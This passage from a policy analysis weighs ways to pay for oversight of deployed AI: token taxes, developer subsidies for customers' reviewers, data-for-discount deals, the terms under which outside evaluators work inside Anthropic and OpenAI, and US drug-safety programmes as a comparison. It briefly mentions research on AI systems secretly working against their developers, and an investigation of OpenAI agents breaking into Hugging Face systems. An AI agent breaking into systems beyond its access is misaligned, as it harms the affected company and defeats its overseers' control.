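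Collecting the tax would be difficult too. A developer would have a reason to overstate tokens to its customers and understate them to the tax authority. Irwin and colleagues want cloud-computing companies to check the count from outside the model. If that failed, the authority would charge a standard amount based on average use, or require the developer to reveal how the model produced its output. They acknowledge that only the last method would work today. A company that runs an open model on its own computers could avoid all the checks.

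They also compare their proposal with a tax on computing operations. If a developer halved the computing needed for 1,000 tokens, they argue, a computing tax on those tokens would halve but a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed sum per token, but revenue from the percentage tax they propose would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to its customers.

Digital Today reports that in May the investor Mark Cuban proposed charging commercial AI providers a fixed sum of less than 50 cents per million tokens, with exemptions for open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices. He expected the charge to raise about $10 billion a year at first, to reduce the US federal debt or help workers affected by AI. Raising that much at 50 cents per million would take about 55 trillion tokens a day. The estimate is plausible, since Aun and colleagues cite official figures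 of more than 140 trillion a day in China by March 2026. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that the tax would make foreign models more attractive and require the government to track all AI use.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044; U.S. Congress, 2026), proposed by three House Democrats led by Greg Casar, would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI, whichever produces more tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. Casar explains in a *NY Times* interview, excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, a company would pay the token tax only if its tokens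 were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue.

The bill would put the money into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* lists the jobs the agency would support, including childcare, healthcare, housing construction and scientific research. Overseeing AI is not on the list, although a grant for healthcare jobs might conceivably pay for some oversight. The bill would also tax a company that runs an open-weight model itself, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

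The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a tax expert quoted in Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* had heard of no interest from Republicans, and President Trump could veto the bill.

Some supporters would collect the money before deciding how to spend it. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. The government would hold the money in a protected fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticise lawmakers for choosing between taxes before settling what a tax is for. If the purpose were to pay for oversight, for instance,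 exempting businesses or open models would make little sense, since a hospital that runs its own model still has to check the results.

### How much oversight a token tax could fund

Suppose one of the lender's drafts uses 5,000 tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on it is:

5,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0025

The lender needs $0.50 per draft for oversight, which is 200 times the tax on each draft. On 100,000 drafts a month, the tax would raise $250, enough for about 42 of the lender's 5,000 reviews. One minute of a reviewer's time costs as much as the tax on 2 million tokens.

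The amount a percentage tax raises depends on the model's price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives prices from $0.15 to $15 per million tokens for models that newer ones have since replaced. At $15 per million, a 5,000-token draft costs 7.5 cents.

| Proposal | Rate | Tax on the draft at $15 per million tokens | What it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and colleagues | 10% of the price, as an example | $0.0075, unless the lender is exempt | Government revenue |
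| Mark Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Under $0.0025 | Debt reduction or help for workers |
| H.R. 10044 | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue | $0.00225 | Job creation |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | $0.0075 | Future help for displaced workers |

At $0.15 per million tokens, the percentage taxes would raise a hundredth as much. A lender that switched to a cheaper, less accurate model would therefore pay less towards oversight, even though its drafts would need more checking. To raise $0.50 from a 5,000-token draft, a government would have to charge $100 per million tokens, more than six times the highest of those prices.

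The revenue from a token tax could still be useful if the government spent it selectively. The $10 billion a year that Cuban expected would pay for about 80,000 full-time reviewers at $60 an hour. Most AI outputs, such as recipes and holiday plans, need no professional review. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on 200 outputs of 5,000 tokens each would cover the full cost of overseeing one of the lender's drafts. People who use AI for harmless purposes would then subsidise lenders and hospitals that use it for risky ones. The tax would add only a quarter of a cent to each of the lending desk's drafts, so the desk would have almost no reason to limit its use.

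## Subsidies from AI developers

Instead of paying a token tax to a government, a developer could subsidise its customers' oversight directly by giving them money, staff, tools or discounts. Each form of subsidy covers a different cost for the customer.

### Forms of subsidy

Suppose the hypothetical lender pays the developer $0.40 a draft, or $40,000 a month. The lender still spends $50,000 a month on oversight, including $30,000 on reviewers' time.

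| Form of subsidy | What becomes cheaper | What the lender still has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for reviewers' wages | Each review | Software, training, audits and delays |
| Usage discount tied to proof of review | The AI itself | The reviews that earn the discount |
| Seconded staff | Training and technical investigation | Judgements about loans and borrowers |
| Free monitoring tools | Software | People to establish the right answers and act on alerts |
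| Payment per confirmed error | Reviews that find errors | Reviews that find none, and the work of proving each error |

The effect of a discount for oversight depends on what proof of review the developer requires. A 25% discount would save the lender $10,000 a month. If the developer accepted a log of 5,000 approvals as proof, staff could approve the drafts without reading them, at ten seconds each, for about $833 in staff time. Results on sentinel tasks would be better proof. A discount also makes AI cheaper, so the lender may expand its use of AI faster than it expands its review team.

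Engineers seconded to the lender remain the developer's employees. They may trace a fault in the model quickly, but they are unlikely to know how the lender treats irregular income, and the lender loses their knowledge when they leave.

In 2024 Epic, which sells patient-record software and predictive models to US hospitals, released a free, open-source tool called seismometer that measures how well a model performs on a hospital's own patients. The hospital still needs staff to interpret the results and decide whether to keep using the model.

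A subsidy paid per error shrinks as the AI improves. If the developer paid $500 for each of the 60 errors that the lender's reviewers correct, it would pay $30,000 a month, the full cost of their 5,000 reviews. If the AI's error rate halved, the developer would pay only $15,000, but the reviews would cost the same. Software companies have long paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started such a scheme in 2023. It offered $200 to $20,000 per flaw but excluded wrong answers from the model.

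There is no well-known case of a developer paying the wages of its customers' reviewers. A private contract could include such a payment without outsiders knowing, but for now arguments about wage subsidies rest mostly on theory and on examples from other industries.

### Why a developer might pay

The developer profits whenever a customer uses its system, so it seems fair that it should help pay for using the system safely. Its profit limits how much it can contribute. If half of the lender's $40,000 AI bill is profit, the developer would lose money on the contract by paying the $30,000 review bill. The full $50,000 for oversight is more than the entire AI bill. Competing developers would also recover much of any subsidy through higher prices.

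A subsidy can still be useful when customers fund it through higher prices. Suppose a developer charges ten customers an extra $1,000 each and gives $2,000 to each of the five that can show they review carefully. The developer breaks even, and those five customers each gain $1,000 at the expense of the other five.

A stronger argument is that the developer can use an error found at one customer to help all the others. As with the older X-ray machines, a correction too expensive for any one customer can be well worth its cost when all of them benefit.

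This applies only to faults in the shared product. The developer learns little of general use from a local fault such as UW Health's changed template. It also has to check what reviewers report. Of the 109 changes the lender's reviewers make in a month, 49 are mistakes, so a developer that trained its model on all of them would teach it the wrong answer 45% of the time.

Supporters also expect a developer to improve its product if errors cost it money. Suppose a $200,000 improvement would halve the error rate. At $500 per confirmed error, the improvement would save the developer $15,000 a month at one lender and pay for itself in just over 13 months. With 20 such lenders, it would pay for itself within a month.

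But the developer pays only for errors that reviewers correct, and the lender's reviewers correct only 3% of the AI's errors, so a payment of $500 per correction averages $15 per error. If each error did $1,000 of harm, the developer would have to pay about $33,000 per correction for the average payment per error to match that harm, which would give lenders a strong incentive to invent errors. The developer could also save money by rejecting claims or by avoiding the customers that look hardest for errors.

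### Why its money might do harm

Reviewers may go easy on whoever funds them, as Gujarat's auditors did when factories chose and paid them. The risk is somewhat lower for a deployer's reviewers, because some of the AI's mistakes harm their employer, which wants to know about them. A wage grant that the developer can withdraw encourages leniency, while payment per error encourages complaints. Free tools can introduce a less visible bias. For instance, a developer might give a hospital a dashboard that shows average accuracy but not accuracy for older patients, and a hospital that relied on it might never check how well the AI works for that group.

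The deployer may also cut its own spending on review. If the developer gives the lender $15,000 a month and the lender reduces its own review budget by the same amount, the review rate stays at 5%. Experience with public grants suggests that recipients would not always cut their spending by the full amount, though company managers may behave differently from local governments. James Hines and Richard Thaler's *The Flypaper Effect* (1995) reviews evidence that grants to US local governments raise spending by much more than an equal rise in residents' incomes does.

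The developer could discourage the lender from cutting its own spending on review by matching only what the lender spends above its existing $30,000. Each further $6 review would then cost the lender $3. New customers, however, have no past budget to compare with. Matching may also be too little, since it would cover only half the cost, or $2, of the $4 review in the earlier example, which would need a subsidy of at least $2.60.

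Small developers may be unable to compete if customers come to expect such help. A support programme costing $2 million a year comes to $2,000 per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers and $200,000 per customer for a start-up with ten. Paying per error is easier for a start-up because the total grows with the number of customers, although one serious fault could still bankrupt it. An industry fund could spread that risk.

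Subsidies can also discourage customers from switching developers. Suppose a rival offers the lender a system at the same price with half the errors. Switching would prevent about 970 wrong decisions a month but cost the lender its $15,000 subsidy. It would lose money by switching unless each wrong decision cost it more than about $15. Monitoring tools that work only with the first developer's system would make switching harder still. Natarajan and colleagues advise health systems to design workflows that let them replace one validated tool with another without rebuilding everything around it. Open-source monitoring tools would make switching easier, as would a subsidy that continued for a few months after the customer left.

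### Lower prices in return for data

Developers give some of their support in exchange for data. Natarajan and colleagues warn that when a hospital grants commercial rights to clinical data in return for a lower price on an AI tool, the vendor may use the data to train and market new models without sharing the profits. Outside medicine, OpenAI gave some users of its developer platform free daily tokens in 2025 if they let it train on their inputs and outputs.

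These deals can hide the net cost of oversight, because reviewers produce some of the data. Suppose a vendor offers the small hospital from the earlier example a $150,000 licence for $100,000 in return for its X-rays and the radiologists' corrections. If a radiologist spends one minute on each of 10,000 images, at $4.74 a minute, the corrections cost the hospital $47,400. The $50,000 discount roughly covers this, but it appears in the hospital's accounts as cheaper software. The radiology department still looks like a pure expense, so a manager might cut the reviews without realising they helped earn the discount.

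The hospital may also have sold the rights too cheaply. If another buyer would have paid $80,000 for them, the hospital is $30,000 worse off, even though the deal appears to save it $50,000. Patients bear the risk to their privacy and may receive none of the saving.

Natarajan and colleagues want hospitals to count the data rights they give vendors as part of what they pay. A hospital could ask every vendor for two prices, one with the rights and one without, and credit the difference to the department whose staff produce the data. A time limit on the rights would help less than it seems to, because a vendor cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from the data.

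### Who pays the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI began to bring outside evaluators into their offices. These evaluators examine how the developers train and test models and whether their safeguards work. They do not check a deployer's loan decisions or scans, but their agreements with the developers are among the few public examples of the terms on which a developer supports its own critics.

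Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, access similar to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that they should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. It raised $71 million in six months. It takes no money from the developers it evaluates or from their employees, but it accepts free access to their models.

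At OpenAI, METR works alongside Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems could secretly work against their developers, and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. It is less clear who pays for Apollo's and Goodfire's work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

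Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The fee is probably small for a firm of Accenture's size, but Accenture has more to lose than the fee because the two companies also have a joint business that helps others adopt Claude.

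Donations do not remove every conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators share donors, board members and former employers with one another and with the AI industry. These ties might make evaluators lenient, but some of the same donors fund this work because they fear AI, which could make evaluators harsher. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

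### Terms that could protect independence

A developer that cannot veto findings has less power over the people it supports. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, though it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

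Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such restrictions on evidence can partly have the effect of a veto, because readers have less reason to believe a conclusion without its evidence. Both evaluators may still explain how the restrictions affected their work.

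The right to publish matters for deployers too. If a hospital's developer-funded reviewers find that a tool misses tumours in images from older X-ray machines, other hospitals need to know. The contract should allow the hospital to warn them without the developer's consent, while protecting patients' records and the developer's code. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. Delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. With a diagnostic fault, other hospitals go on relying on the tool while they wait, so any delay should be short and set in advance.

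Fixed funding for several years makes it harder for a developer to punish bad news. If the lender receives $180,000 a year, and reporting a serious fault raises the chance of losing next year's grant by 20 percentage points, the report costs it $36,000 on average. A three-year grant postpones that pressure until renewal approaches. OpenAI's pilots are much shorter, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even though it takes no fee.

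If a third party, such as an independent pool, pays the reviewers, the developer no longer pays them directly but can still control them in other ways. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce says it will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Deployers could adopt the same term for requests to see a developer's logs.

A developer can also control outside researchers' work by limiting their time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

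Critics expect similar problems with the new pilots. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that few of them are allowed to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

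### Drug safety programmes in the United States

In American medicine, producers have long had to organise oversight while their customers do much of the work. Under a 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the manufacturer of a risky drug to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. Under the strictest programmes, doctors and pharmacies must register, and patients may need regular tests before they can collect the drug. The manufacturer pays for the database, training materials and call centre, but usually doesn't pay clinics and pharmacies for the staff time they supply.

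Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, shows how much work that can involve. It occasionally causes a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so patients had blood tests weekly for six months, fortnightly for the next six and monthly thereafter. That is about 39 tests in the first year. If ordering, checking and recording each one took ten minutes, a clinic with 100 new patients would spend 650 hours, or $39,000 at $60 an hour. When the manufacturers introduced a new version of the programme in November 2021, callers waited so long that the FDA temporarily let pharmacists dispense the drug without the programme's authorisation.

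The testing probably saved lives. A 1998 study of an earlier clozapine registry counted 12 deaths from the blood disorder among about 99,500 US patients. Based on earlier rates, there could have been as many as 149. The original manufacturer ran the registry and its employees wrote the study, and better treatment may explain part of the difference. By 2025 the FDA had concluded that the REMS was no longer necessary and was making it harder for patients to get the drug. It ended the programme that June but kept the warning about blood tests on the label.

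Other programmes have weaker results. iPLEDGE requires pregnancy tests for women taking the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. A 2011 study of a California health system found 2.67 pregnancies during treatment per 1,000 courses under iPLEDGE, compared with 3.11 under the less strict programme it replaced, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who prescribed fast-acting fentanyl had to certify that they understood it was only for patients already used to opioids. A 2019 study in *JAMA* found that between 35% and 55% of the patients who received it were not already used to opioids.

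Manufacturers also assess their own programmes. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 of these assessments and found that nearly half lacked information the FDA had requested. The FDA judged that only seven of the programmes had met all their goals. An AI developer that paid for its customers' oversight and then reported on how well that oversight worked would have the same conflict of interest.

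Drug companies have used safety requirements against competitors as well. When clozapine went on sale in the United States in 1990, its manufacturer, Sandoz, sold it only with its own blood-monitoring service, at nearly $9,000 a year per patient. Sandoz ended the arrangement after state and federal authorities challenged it under competition law. Later, some brand-name manufacturers cited REMS restrictions when they refused to sell samples to generic manufacturers, which need the samples to show that their copies are equivalent. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that lets generic manufacturers sue for them.
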